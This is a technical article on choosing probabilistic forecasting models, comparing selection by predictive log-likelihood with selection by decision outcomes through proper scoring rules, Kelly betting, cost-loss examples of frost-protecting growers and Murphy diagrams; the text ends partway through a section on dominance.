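# Choosing probabilistic forecasting models by decision outcomes or by predictive log-likelihood

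## What does it mean to judge a forecast by a score or by a decision?

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the possible values of something not yet known, such as whether it will freeze tonight or how many patients a hospital will admit next week. The full set of these probabilities is the predictive distribution. People who rely on such forecasts often have several models to choose from and need a way to tell which is best.

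Judging a forecast by a score means checking how much probability the model gave to what then happened. The predictive log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities over many forecasts, and the model with the highest total is chosen. Judging a forecast by a decision means comparing what someone gained or lost by acting on each model's forecasts. The two methods often lead to the same choice. When they don't, more data may not resolve the difference, because they measure different things.

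*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the scoring of probability forecasts to meteorology, where Glenn Brier published a score in 1950. I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952.

### From forecast to payoff

Take a fruit grower who decides each evening whether to protect the crop against frost. The grower has a forecast F, a set of possible actions, and a cost function c(a, y), which gives the cost of taking action a when the outcome turns out to be y. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, describe the use of weather forecasts in these terms. The grower works out the expected cost of each action, treating F as true, and takes the cheapest:

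δ(F) = the action a that minimises E c(a, Y), where Y follows F.

This action is the Bayes act. By morning the grower knows the temperature and pays the cost c(δ(F), y). The negative of this cost is the realised utility, the payoff from having acted on the forecast.

An evaluator can grade the model at two points along this chain. Raeth and Ludwig call them the forecast level, where the evaluator compares F directly with y, and the decision level, where the evaluator looks at the cost that followed from acting on F. Grading at the decision level ignores much of the information in F. Suppose protection costs C and always works, and frost on an unprotected crop costs L. Protecting is then cheaper whenever the probability of frost, p, satisfies pL > C, so the grower acts when p exceeds C/L, the decision threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, the grower protects the crop whether the forecast is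 0.4 or 0.6, but moving the forecast from 0.19 to 0.21 changes the decision.

Other decisions use more of the distribution. In Raeth and Ludwig's wind power task, a producer chooses how much electricity to promise. The producer earns more for a larger promise but pays a penalty for any shortfall, so the best promise depends on the whole range of likely wind speeds.

*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) named the two ways of judging a forecast quality and value, terms that forecasters still use. Quality is the correspondence between forecasts and observations. Value is the incremental benefit, economic or otherwise, that decision-makers get from using the forecasts. Because the benefit is incremental, a grower who would have covered the trees anyway gains nothing from an excellent frost forecast. The essay also describes a third kind of goodness, consistency, which is the match between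 a forecast and what the forecaster believes.

Evaluators have mostly measured forecast quality. Two decades after Murphy's essay, *Wind Energy* (2013) described how better scores benefit decision-makers as still unclear, especially for those who use forecasts badly. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022) reports repeated criticism of researchers who compare price forecasts by statistical error alone.

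### The common scores

The log score of a forecast is

log p(y),

the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, or of the probability density if the outcome is a continuous quantity. Higher is better. A forecast of 0.9 for an event that occurs earns −0.105, a forecast of 0.1 earns −2.303, and a forecast of zero earns minus infinity. Many papers put a minus sign in front and treat the result as a penalty, which changes nothing of substance.

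When a forecast is a single number m, the usual measures are squared error, (m − y)², and absolute error, |m − y|. Squared error penalises one large miss more than several small ones that add up to the same size, and the mean of the distribution minimises its expected value. Absolute error counts each unit of miss equally, and the median minimises its expected value.

The Brier score applies squared error to a probability:

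(p − y)², with y = 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not.

It runs from 0 for a confident forecast that proves right to 1 for a confident forecast that proves wrong. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends the Brier score to numerical outcomes:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

Here F(x) is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below x, and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the outcome y is at or below x and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is therefore the Brier score for "at or below x", added up over every x. For a single-number forecast, it reduces to absolute error. The CRPS also rewards forecasts for placing probability near the outcome. The log score depends only on the density at the exact outcome, so a forecast can score very badly even with nearly all its probability close by, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out.

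A score is proper if forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe. Write S(P, Q) for the expected score of forecast P when outcomes follow Q. For a score where higher is better, propriety means

S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

and the score is strictly proper if only P = Q reaches the maximum. The log score, the Brier score and the CRPS are all strictly proper. Absolute error, when someone applies it to probabilities, is not proper at all. If the true chance of frost is 0.3, a forecast of q has an expected absolute error of 0.3 + 0.4q, which is smallest at q = 0. The honest forecast gets 0.42 and a flat denial that frost can happen gets 0.30.

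A decision problem induces a score, which is the cost c(δ(F), y) of taking the Bayes act δ(F) for forecast F when the outcome is y. This score is always proper, because when outcomes follow Q no action has a lower expected cost than δ(Q). It is often not strictly proper, since many different forecasts lead to the same act. Conversely, every proper score comes from some utility function. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) gives a short proof, in which the action is announcing a distribution and the utility is the score, and credits the equivalence to work such as L. J. Savage's of 1971. Raeth and Ludwig conclude that anyone who adopts the CRPS has assumed a cost structure, whether or not it resembles the user's; the same is true of the log score.

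Regret puts a figure on what a bad forecast costs its user:

regret = E c(δ(F), Y) − E c(δ(Q), Y), where Y follows the true distribution Q.

It is the extra expected cost of acting on F when the user could have acted on the truth, and it is zero whenever F leads to the right action, however wrong its probabilities. For the log score, the corresponding shortfall is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

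KL(Q‖P) = Σ q(y) log (q(y)/p(y)),

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous outcomes. It is zero only when the forecast matches the truth exactly.

### Why model selection defaults to the log score

Choosing a model is also a decision, and *Bayesian Aggregation* (Yao, 2019) treats it formally as one, with the candidate models as the possible actions. Each model has a predictive density p, and a utility function u(p, y) measures how well that density performs when the outcome is y. The best model has the highest expected utility over future outcomes. Nobody knows the distribution of those outcomes, so analysts usually estimate the expected utility by cross-validation. They hold back part of the data, fit the model to the rest, and score its forecasts of the part held back.

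This set-up leaves the choice of u open. It could be the negative of the grower's bill, but in practice it is most often log p(y), largely because nobody has specified the costs. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) ranks a measure tailored to the application first and treats generic scores as a fallback for when information on costs and benefits is missing. *Better together?* (2017) justifies its default similarly, noting that a utility that is both faithful to the scientific question and feasible to compute can be hard to formulate.

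Among the generic scores, the log score has some real attractions. Under mild conditions it is the only proper score that depends solely on the density at the observed outcome, and Yao recommends it partly for that reason. Maximising it over a model's parameters is maximum likelihood estimation, so the same quantity serves for fitting and for comparison. (In certain betting markets it even measures how fast a bettor's wealth grows.) And it has a clean interpretation. If outcomes follow a density q, then

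E log p(Y) = E log q(Y) − KL(q‖p).

The first term on the right is the same for every candidate, so the model with the highest expected log score has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. Piironen and Vehtari (2015) use the log score for similar information-theoretic reasons in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, but acknowledge that a particular application may call for another utility.

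If one of the candidates is exactly right, the choice of score matters much less. Every strictly proper score will rank the true distribution first given enough data, and acting on that distribution minimises expected loss for every user. The choice matters more when the model family {P_θ} is misspecified, meaning that no parameter value θ makes P_θ equal to the true distribution Q. Yao regards misspecification as normal in applied work. Waghmare and Ziegel note that when all the available forecasts are imperfect, different proper scores can rank them differently even after infinitely many observations.

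*Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence* (Choi, Spencer and Dey, 2026) gives an example in which the log score's ranking of two models depends on a few extreme values. Four-fifths of the simulated data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the rest from a normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The candidate models are the narrower normal, which fits most of the data, and a heavy-tailed t distribution wrongly centred at 3. For an observation at 0, the normal model's log score is better by about 2.7. For an observation at 20, which the wider normal will occasionally produce, the normal model scores about −201 and the t distribution −8.5. That single observation cancels the normal model's advantage on some 70 observations at the centre, so the t distribution can win the comparison. Choi and colleagues regard this as a defect,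 since most predictions concern the centre, but the t distribution might be the right choice for someone whose losses come from extreme values.

### Two models and two growers

A smaller example shows the disagreement using only arithmetic. In it, two kinds of day are equally common. The true probability of frost is 0.3 on low-risk days and 0.9 on high-risk days. Model A forecasts 0.15 on low-risk days and 0.9 on high-risk days, while Model B forecasts 0.3 and 0.6, so each model is exactly right on only one kind of day.

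| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast on low-risk days (truth 0.3) | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Forecast on high-risk days (truth 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Expected log score (higher is better) | −0.504 | −0.581 |
| Expected Brier score (lower is better) | 0.161 | 0.195 |
| Expected absolute error (lower is better) | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Average daily cost if protection costs 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Average daily cost if protection costs 70 | 50 | 60 |

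Model A scores better than Model B on all three statistical measures. A's error on low-risk days lowers its expected log score on those days by 0.072, while B's larger error on high-risk days lowers its expected log score on those days by 0.226.

Suppose frost on an unprotected crop costs 100. A grower who can protect for 20 should do so when the forecast probability of frost exceeds 0.2. Model B's forecasts of 0.3 and 0.6 are both above this threshold, so a grower who follows it protects every day and pays 20. Model A forecasts 0.15 on low-risk days, so a grower who follows it protects only on high-risk days. Frost arrives on three in ten low-risk days, which makes the average loss on those days 30. The average cost across all days is 25, so model A is more expensive to follow than model B even though it has the better log score.

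A grower whose protection costs 70 has a threshold of 0.7. On low-risk days, the grower rightly goes without protection under either model, at an average cost of 30. On high-risk days, the grower protects under A's forecast of 0.9, at a cost of 70, but not under B's forecast of 0.6, and then loses 90 on average. The overall average cost is 50 with A and 60 with B, so choosing by likelihood would have given this grower the better model.

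Both models make errors, and which error costs a user money depends on the user's decision. A's error matters only to users with thresholds between 0.15 and 0.3, and B's only to users with thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9. All other users act the same under either model. For instance, at a protection cost of 50, both growers pay 40.

Frost comes on 60% of days overall. If the first grower, whose threshold is 0.2, knew only that figure, they would protect every day and pay 20. By Murphy's notion of value, model B is therefore worth nothing to this grower, and model A is worse than having no forecast. Yet A's expected log score is far better than the −0.673 of a constant forecast of 0.6.

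A forecast can also lead to low costs while misleading its user about what those costs will be. Raeth and Ludwig therefore also check decision calibration, the match between the cost a user would expect from the forecast and the cost the user pays on average. This would matter to a grower setting a budget. The second grower, following model A, takes the best action every day but expects to pay 42.50 and pays 50, because the model forecasts half the true risk on low-risk days.

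More data will not make A the better model for the first grower, who can protect for 20. After 100 days, A's expected lead in log-likelihood is about 7.7, which corresponds to odds of more than 2,000 to one in its favour. After 1,000 days the expected lead is about 77, but this grower still loses 5 a day by following A.

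## When does log-likelihood measure what a decision-maker earns?

Every proper score is the payoff from some decision. For the log score, the decision is how to divide money between bets. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games while bookmakers still take bets at the original odds. If the wire has no errors, the gambler should stake everything on every game.

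Suppose instead that the wire is right only 60% of the time and the odds are even. Staking everything still maximises expected wealth, which grows sixfold over ten bets. But the gambler has only a 0.6% chance of surviving those ten bets with any money at all. Kelly therefore looked for the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. If the gambler stakes a fraction f of current wealth each time, a win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. With a probability p of winning, the average growth in the logarithm of wealth settles at

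G = p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

A gambler who bets repeatedly at even odds, with a probability p > 1/2 of winning each bet, maximizes the long-run growth rate of their wealth by staking a fraction f = 2p − 1 of it each time. With a 60% chance of winning, the gambler should stake 20% of their wealth, which then grows in the long run by about 2% per bet.

### From stakes to the log score

The same reasoning applies to any number of outcomes. Outcome i has true probability p_i, the bettor forecasts its probability as q_i, and a contract that pays 1 if it happens has market price m_i. At fair odds with no fees, the prices add up to 1, so they can be treated as the market's probabilities.

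The bettor spends a fraction a_i of wealth on outcome i. If outcome i happens, wealth is multiplied by a_i/m_i. The bettor can spend everything without taking any risk, because buying each outcome in proportion to its price returns the same wealth whatever happens. Judged by the bettor's own forecast, expected log growth is

Σ q_i log(a_i/m_i) = Σ q_i log(q_i/m_i) − KL(q‖a).

Only the last term depends on the stakes, and it is zero when a = q. The best plan is therefore to divide wealth in proportion to the forecast, whatever the prices, as Kelly observed.

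When outcome i happens, this bettor's wealth is multiplied by q_i/m_i, so its logarithm changes by

log q_i − log m_i,

which is the forecaster's log score minus the market's, as MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, points out. It holds for each bet as well as on average. Over a series of bets, the total growth in log wealth equals the forecaster's predictive log-likelihood minus the market's.

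Averaging over the true probabilities gives the growth formula:

expected log growth = Σ p_i log(q_i/m_i) = KL(p‖m) − KL(p‖q).

The first term on the right measures the market's error, and the second measures the forecaster's. A bettor's wealth grows in the long run only if the forecast is closer to the truth than the market is. A forecaster who copies the market earns nothing, even if the market's log score is good.

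When two forecasters bet at the same prices, the market's error affects both equally and cancels out of the comparison. Ranking them by log score then gives the same order as ranking them by how fast their wealth grows, and the ratio of their wealth is the likelihood ratio of their models.

In the frost example, if two people bet on frost at the same odds for 100 days, the one who followed model A would typically end with about 2,200 times as much money as the one who followed model B. But the grower who can protect the crop at a cost of 20 still does better with model B.

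*Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) compares models by having them bet against each other. Two bettors, Bob and Alice, start with $50 each. Bob's model gives the home team an 80% chance of winning a basketball game, and Alice's gives it 50%. Their wagers match at a price of 65%, the average of their forecasts weighted by their bankrolls. If the home team wins, Bob has $50 × 0.80/0.65 = $61.54. Bayes' rule, starting from equal odds on the two models, gives Bob's model a posterior probability of 61.5%. Each bettor's share of the money equals the posterior probability of that bettor's model.

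### What the result assumes

The match between log score and growth depends on several conditions:

- The bettor has logarithmic utility, or reinvests everything in a game with no set end.
- There is a bet on every outcome, with no fees.
- The bettor can stake any fraction of wealth, and stakes the full amount that the forecast calls for.
- The bettor's stakes are too small to move prices, and all forecasters face the same prices.
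- Each bet pays out before the next forecast arrives.

Kelly used the logarithm because it adds up over repeated bets, which lets the law of large numbers apply, not because he assumed that the gambler values money logarithmically. He accepted that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler weighs being broke against having a fortune. For a gambler with logarithmic utility, the number of bets does not change the right stake, because Kelly betting is identical to maximising expected log utility, as *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) observes.

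Fees can change the ranking. Suppose a contract on either side of a yes/no question costs 0.52, so the two prices add up to 1.04. Forecasts between 0.48 and 0.52 lead to no bet, so differences between them don't affect wealth. If the true probability is 0.6, a forecast of 0.70 has a better expected log score than a forecast of 0.47 (−0.696 against −0.707), but its user loses about 1.0% per bet and the other user about 0.5%. The user with the 0.70 forecast bets on the correct side but stakes too much for the true edge, while the other stakes very little on the wrong side.

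Large bettors move the price against themselves. If Bob believes his forecast of 80%, he can expect faster growth from betting as though he believed about 72%, because a smaller stake moves the price less. This matters in parimutuel betting, where all the stakes go into one pool that the winners share. *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* derives a competitive score from forecasters who bet as Kelly prescribes, and finds that the score is not proper.

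The timing of payouts matters when forecasters revise their probabilities before the outcome is known. In Beuoy's full example, Bob's forecasts for the home team at the start of each quarter are 80%, 50%, 50% and 80%, and Alice's are 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%. Their average log scores are equal because they use the same four numbers. Yet Alice gains $9.45 from Bob whichever team wins, because Bob keeps moving to a probability that she already holds. By the last quarter they agree, and all their bets cancel.

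### A bettor with a fixed stake

Kelly's paper also describes a gambler to whom the result does not apply. His wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return, and Kelly notes that he will eventually get ahead of anyone who bets the dollar differently.

For this gambler, the log score can rank forecasts badly. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.6 and a market price of 0.5, so the odds are even. The fixed-stake bettor puts one unit on the side the forecast favours. If q is the forecast probability, the Kelly bettor stakes a fraction 2q − 1 of current wealth on the event, or 1 − 2q against it when q is below 0.5. The table also includes a cautious bettor who stakes a third of the Kelly amount.

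| Forecast | Expected log score | Log growth per bet, full Kelly | Log growth per bet, one-third Kelly | Average gain per bet, one-unit stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (the truth) | −0.673 | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.2 |
| 0.55 | −0.678 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.2 |
| 0.45 | −0.718 | −0.025 | −0.007 | −0.2 |
| 0.95 | −1.229 | −0.536 | 0.015 | 0.2 |

The forecast of 0.95 has by far the worst log score. A Kelly bettor who trusts it stakes 90% of their wealth each time, so one loss leaves them with a tenth of what they had. They need between three and four wins to make up for each loss, but on average they get only one and a half. A fixed-stake bettor only needs the forecast to be on the right side of 0.5, so they earn as much with 0.95 as with the true probability. With 0.45 they lose money over time, even though its log score is much better than that of 0.95.

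The one-third Kelly column is perhaps more surprising, because this bettor varies the stakes and reinvests the winnings, yet earns more from the forecast of 0.95 than from the true probability of 0.60. Cutting the stake to a third is equivalent to betting the full Kelly amount on a forecast moved two-thirds of the way to the market price. This turns 0.95 into 0.65, which is close to the true probability, and 0.60 into 0.53, which is too low. MacKay describes betting a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount as common practice, because growth falls quickly when bettors overestimate their edge. People who already protect themselves against overconfidence this way have less need for a score that penalizes it heavily.

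A bettor with good probabilities can earn much more by varying the stake. *The Kelly Criterion*, an online tutorial, considers a player who starts with $100 and bets at even odds on a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads. Betting $1 on each of 300 tosses brings an expected gain of $60. If 180 tosses came up heads, this fixed-stake player would earn $60 whether the forecast was 0.6 or 0.55. Full Kelly betting would turn the $100 into about $42,000 with the true probability and about $9,100 with a forecast of 0.55.

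### What replaces the log score for other utilities

A bettor may be free to vary the stakes but value money differently from Kelly's gambler. With a utility function U, the bettor chooses a final wealth W_i for each outcome to maximise

Σ q_i U(W_i), subject to Σ m_i W_i = 1.

The constraint makes the whole position cost exactly the bettor's starting wealth of 1. At the best choice, the ratio q_i U′(W_i)/m_i is the same for every outcome. The forecast's score is U(W_i) for the outcome i that happens. With logarithmic utility, W_i = q_i/m_i, which gives the log score.

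Square-root utility, which describes someone more willing to take risks, gives a different rule. At even odds on two outcomes, the score is proportional to

q_i / √(q_1² + q_2²).

Statisticians know this as the spherical score, and MacKay lists it with the Brier and log scores as one of three classic cases.

The spherical score can disagree with the likelihood after only two bets. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to two events, the odds are even, and both events happen. The model's likelihood is 0.27, against 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 each time. A Kelly bettor who follows the model gains 8% over the two bets. A bettor with square-root utility takes larger positions and so loses more on the second bet. Starting each bet with a wealth of 1, this bettor finishes the first with 1.98 and the second with 0.31. The average utility is 0.98, compared with 1 for not betting at all.

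Friedman and Sandow (2006), in *Utility functions that lead to the likelihood ratio*, study a decision-maker who can bet on every outcome in a market and rates models by the average utility they would have produced on test data. They prove that this ranks models by their likelihood ratio if and only if the utility is a generalised logarithm, such as the logarithm of wealth above a fixed sum that the bettor has put aside. With any other utility, the rankings by average utility and by likelihood can differ.

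Still, changing the utility doesn't necessarily change the ranking. In the example with a true probability of 0.6, a bettor with square-root utility would also rank 0.55 first, 0.45 second and 0.95 last. The reversal in that example comes from the limit on the stake. An overconfident forecast will usually hurt a user who can bet more when more confident, whatever their exact utility function.

Each utility function also has its own counterpart to the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(p‖q). It is the expected utility of betting on the true probabilities p minus the expected utility of betting on the forecast q, which is the bettor's regret in units of utility. *Learning Probabilistic Models* (Friedman and Sandow, 2003) uses a generalised divergence of this kind to measure how far a fitted model departs from a benchmark.

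Utility also affects how much a good forecast is worth. *Economic Interpretation of Probabilities Estimated by Maximum Likelihood or Score* shows that maximum likelihood picks the probabilities that would have earned a log-utility investor the most on the data used for fitting. For other investors, those probabilities can be too cautious or too bold, and a very risk-averse investor may need a much bolder forecast to get the same benefit. Suppose two investors can bet at even odds on an event that both correctly believe has a 0.6 probability. The first has log utility, stakes 20% of their wealth, and values the bet as much as a certain gain of 2%. The second has utility −1/W³, where W is wealth, stakes only 5%, and values the bet at 0.5%. The second investor would need a correct forecast of about 0.69 for the bet to be worth 2% to them.

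In *Tailored scoring rules for probabilities*, Johnstone, Jose and Winkler (2011) build a score for an expert's forecasts from the client's own decision problem and utility function, so that the expert does well when the client does. Where no convenient formula exists, they compute the score numerically and suggest giving it to the expert as a graph or table.

A tailored score can treat an event and its absence differently. For earthquake warnings, MacKay suggests a proper score of 1 − q when there is no earthquake and 1 − q + log q when there is one, where q is the forecast probability of an earthquake. A forecaster who raises q from one in a million to one in ten loses almost a tenth of the usual reward on each day without an earthquake, but if one occurs, the logarithmic penalty is 2.3 instead of 13.8.

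A score tailored to a very simple decision is poor for training an expert. The fixed-stake bettor's score is +1 if the forecast favoured the right side and −1 if it favoured the wrong one. This score is proper, but an expert who believes the probability is 0.6 has the same expected score if they report 0.95, because the decision depends only on which side of a single threshold the forecast falls.

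### The log score as a general-purpose choice

The arguments for using the log score outside betting rest on three properties. One is locality: the score depends only on the probability given to what happened. In MacKay's example of a football match between Brazil and Ghana, one forecaster gives probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to a Brazilian win, a draw and a loss, and another gives 55%, 45% and 0%. Brazil wins. The second forecaster gets the better log score, having given the win a higher probability. The first gets the better Brier score, which also depends on how each forecaster divided the remaining probability between the two results that didn't occur. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* strengthens the case by showing that an older proof of the log score's uniqueness still holds without assuming that the score is differentiable.

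Locality matters less to someone whose losses depend on how far off the forecast was. For example, a power company that expected demand of 100 loses much less if demand is 101 than if it is 150.

Additivity means that the total score does not depend on how the evaluator divides up a question. Suppose it rains on both days of a weekend. One forecaster gave a probability of 0.9 to rain on Saturday and 0.4 to rain on Sunday if Saturday was wet. Another gave 0.5 and 0.7. Their probabilities for rain on both days were 0.36 and 0.35, so the log score slightly favours the first forecaster whether the evaluator scores the two days in turn or the weekend as a whole. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the second forecaster does better when the days are scored separately (0.34 against 0.37), but the first does better when the weekend is scored as a whole (0.41 against 0.42).

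The third property is that the log score heavily penalizes errors in probabilities near 0 or 1. If the true probability is p, a small error lowers the expected log score by roughly the squared error divided by 2p(1 − p). The penalty for an error of a given size is about 25 times as large when p is 0.01 as when it is 0.5, while the Brier score penalizes both equally. The heavier penalty is useful if some user might stake nearly everything on the forecast, or might insure against a rare event at a price based on it. If no user can do either, the penalty can lead an evaluator to reject a model for errors that wouldn't reduce its users' earnings.

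The main objection is that few users face Kelly's problem. Kelly considered it essential that the user can reinvest profits and vary the amount at stake. A fruit grower can do neither. The grower's costs add up from night to night instead of multiplying, the crop is the same size however confident the forecast, and there may be no market for betting on frost. Kelly himself thought that the problem of valuing information, in its most general form, could be solved only with a cost function that specifies how bad each error is. He set that approach aside because he found it too general to yield specific results about communication.

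Investors come closer to Kelly's gambler, but even they may not want the forecaster with the best log score. *Log-optimal economic evaluation of probability forecasts* argues that a forecast is worth what it adds to the best portfolio already available. An accurate forecaster adds nothing if its probabilities duplicate those of a model the investor already uses, while a less accurate one with independent information may add a good deal. *Scoring Probability Forecasts by a User's Bets Against a Market Consensus* similarly scores a forecast by how profitably a user could bet on it against the consensus of its competitors, so a forecaster gains nothing by staying close to that consensus.

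## Which decisions does each scoring rule stand for?

The log score stands for the decisions of Kelly's gambler, but it also equals the combined losses of many simpler users, each with a yes-or-no choice like the fruit grower's. The Brier score is the combined loss of users with a different mix of decision thresholds. Writing the scores this way shows which users count most in each, and when switching scores can change which model is chosen.

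An induced score is always proper because no action has a lower expected loss than the Bayes act for the true distribution. Any weighted average of induced scores is also proper, because a forecast that minimizes every user's expected loss also minimizes the weighted average of those losses.

### Adding up the cost-loss problems

From here on, c alone stands for a decision threshold. Set the loss from frost on an unprotected crop to 1, so that protection costs c and a user protects when the forecast probability p exceeds c. Someone who knew the outcome in advance would pay c when frost came and nothing otherwise. The user's excess cost over this ideal is

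The score S_c(p, y) is c after a false alarm (p > c, no frost), 1 − c after a miss (p ≤ c, frost), and 0 otherwise.

Measuring costs from this ideal subtracts the same amount from every forecast, so it doesn't affect any ranking. If thresholds in the crowd have weights w(c), the crowd's total excess cost is

S(p, y) = ∫ S_c(p, y) w(c) dc, with c running from 0 to 1.

For yes-or-no events, every proper score has this form, apart from conventions of sign and scale. In *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015), Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues credit this result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966 and Schervish in 1989. They trace a closely related description of these scores, which uses convex functions, to Savage in 1971.

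The proof is short for a smooth score that gives a perfect forecast a penalty of zero. If the true probability is q, the expected penalty for forecasting p is qS(p, 1) + (1 − q)S(p, 0). Propriety requires this to be lowest at p = q, so its slope there must be zero:

q S′(q, 1) + (1 − q) S′(q, 0) = 0.

Define w(q) as S′(q, 0)/q. Then S′(q, 0) = q w(q) and S′(q, 1) = −(1 − q) w(q). Adding up these slopes, starting from the perfect forecast in each case, gives

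S(p, 0) = ∫ c w(c) dc from 0 to p, and S(p, 1) = ∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc from p to 1.

These are the crowd's total losses from false alarms and from misses. The weights cannot be negative. The slope of the expected penalty at p is (p − q)w(p), so if w(p) were negative, some forecasters could lower their expected penalty by moving p away from the true probability q.

A constant weight of 2 gives a penalty of p² when there is no frost and (1 − p)² when there is. This is the Brier score, which treats all thresholds equally. The weight 1/(c(1 − c)) gives −log(1 − p) and −log p in the same two cases, which is the log score written as a penalty. This weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, about 11 at 0.1 and about 101 at 0.01, so the log score gives most weight to people who act on very small risks or who need near-certainty before they act. The weights near zero add up to infinity, so a forecast of zero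 has an infinite penalty if the event occurs.

Other proper scores correspond to other mixes of decision-makers. MacKay's score for earthquake warnings weights people by 1/c, where c is the probability at which they would act. This weight is large for people who would act on a small risk and close to 1 for those who need near-certainty.

### Models A and B under different weights

In the opening example, following model A leads to wrong decisions only for users with thresholds between 0.15 and 0.3, and following model B only for those with thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9. A is wrong on the low-risk half of days, when the true probability is 0.3, so a user with a threshold c in the first range loses an average of (0.3 − c)/2 a day by following it. A user in the second range likewise loses an average of (0.9 − c)/2 a day by following B.

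Multiplying these losses by a score's weights and integrating over c gives the penalty that each model's error adds to that score.

| Score | Weight on threshold c | Penalty from A's error | Penalty from B's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 2 | 0.011 | 0.045 |
| Log score | 1/(c(1 − c)) | 0.036 | 0.113 |
| MacKay's earthquake score | 1/c | 0.029 | 0.032 |
| One user with threshold 0.2 | all weight on 0.2 | 0.050 | 0 |
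| One user with threshold 0.7 | all weight on 0.7 | 0 | 0.100 |

The first two rows show the differences between the two models' Brier scores (0.034) and log scores (0.077) in the opening example. The last two rows show the growers who pay 20 and 70 for protection. Model A does better on both standard scores because B's error is twice as large, which doubles both the range of users it misleads and their average loss. With constant weights within each range, B would do better only if thresholds between 0.15 and 0.3 had more than four times the weight of those between 0.6 and 0.9. This could be the case in a region where most growers can protect their crops cheaply.

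Ehm and colleagues recommend plotting each forecaster's average S_c against c to compare the forecasters at every threshold. They call the plot a Murphy diagram, after the meteorologist who distinguished quality from value and drew similar plots in 1977. The curves for models A and B coincide except over the two ranges where one model leads its users to the wrong decision. The area under each curve is half the model's Brier score.

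Ehm and colleagues compared two sets of probabilities that the US economy was shrinking in the current quarter. One came from the Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters, and the other from a statistical model that used the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Over 186 quarters, the professionals had the lower average loss at every threshold, but the 95% confidence bands for the difference excluded zero only at low thresholds. The professionals also had the advantage of seeing some of the quarter's data before they answered.

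In the other example, ten artificial forecasters predicted 21 events. One had the lowest loss over a wide range of thresholds, but four others each had the lowest loss, without ties, at some thresholds outside that range.

Small differences between the curves may be due to chance, and confidence bands drawn separately at each threshold don't test the whole curve at once. Yen and Yen (2018), in *Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles*, developed a test of whether a benchmark forecast is at least as good as its rival at every threshold. In one application, they found little evidence that popular predictors of US stock returns beat the historical average under any score the test covers.

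### Decisions about amounts

Many decisions are choices of an amount, such as how many hospital beds to staff. The Bayes act is then a number, and the loss function determines which feature of the predictive distribution it is. For example, it is the mean under squared error and the median under absolute error.

When too little and too much have different costs, the best choice is another quantile. Suppose each missing unit costs u and each surplus unit costs o. Ordering slightly more saves u per unit with probability 1 − F(x) and wastes o per unit with probability F(x). The two balance when

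F(x) = u/(u + o).

If a missing bed costs a hospital nine times as much as an empty one, the hospital should staff for the 90% quantile of demand. A wind power producer who earns 50 for each unit promised and pays a fine of 200 for each unit of shortfall should promise the 25% quantile of output.

Scoring a point forecast with the wrong loss function can rank an uninformed forecaster above an expert. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2010) simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price. A statistician who knew the process generating the prices forecast the true mean each day, while a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The statistician did better on squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist did slightly better on absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). The median minimizes expected absolute error, and the price distribution was so skewed that its median was less than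 half its mean. When the statistician forecast the median instead, the absolute error fell to 0.86.

Scores for forecasts of the mean also break down into simple decisions. Suppose each investor can pay a fixed price θ for an uncertain revenue y, and does so when the forecast x exceeds θ. Compared with perfect foresight, an investor loses |y − θ| when the forecast and the revenue fall on opposite sides of θ, and nothing otherwise. Adding these losses over all prices with equal weight gives (x − y)²/2, so squared error stands for investors whose prices are spread evenly over the whole range. Uneven weights give other scores for which the mean is still the best forecast.

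The CRPS adds up the Brier score over every value z that the outcome might exceed, and the Brier score is an average over decision thresholds. The CRPS therefore represents users with every possible z and every possible decision threshold c, all weighted equally. For temperature forecasts, the degree between 20 and 21°C counts as much as the degree between −1 and 0°C, although only the range near freezing matters to a fruit grower worried about frost. Equivalently, the CRPS averages the costs of people deciding how much to order, whose best orders range over all quantiles of the forecast depending on their ratio of shortage cost to surplus cost.

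The log score of a density cannot be split into scores for threshold decisions, because it depends on the density at the observed value and not on the probability of exceeding any value. The simple list of threshold decisions also does not extend to forecasts over three or more categories. For those forecasts, according to Ehm and colleagues, the proper scores that cannot be split into simpler ones come arbitrarily close to every proper score.

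### When every proper score picks the same model

One forecast dominates another if it is at least as good under every proper score. For a yes-or-no event, this means its curve in the Murphy diagram is never above the other's. A user can then choose between them without knowing the costs.

Dominance is easiest to understand for calibrated forecasts, where frost follows 30% of the forecasts of 0.3, and so on. A user with threshold c who follows a calibrated forecast X pays c when X is above c and X on average when it is not, which makes the expected cost

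E min(c, X).

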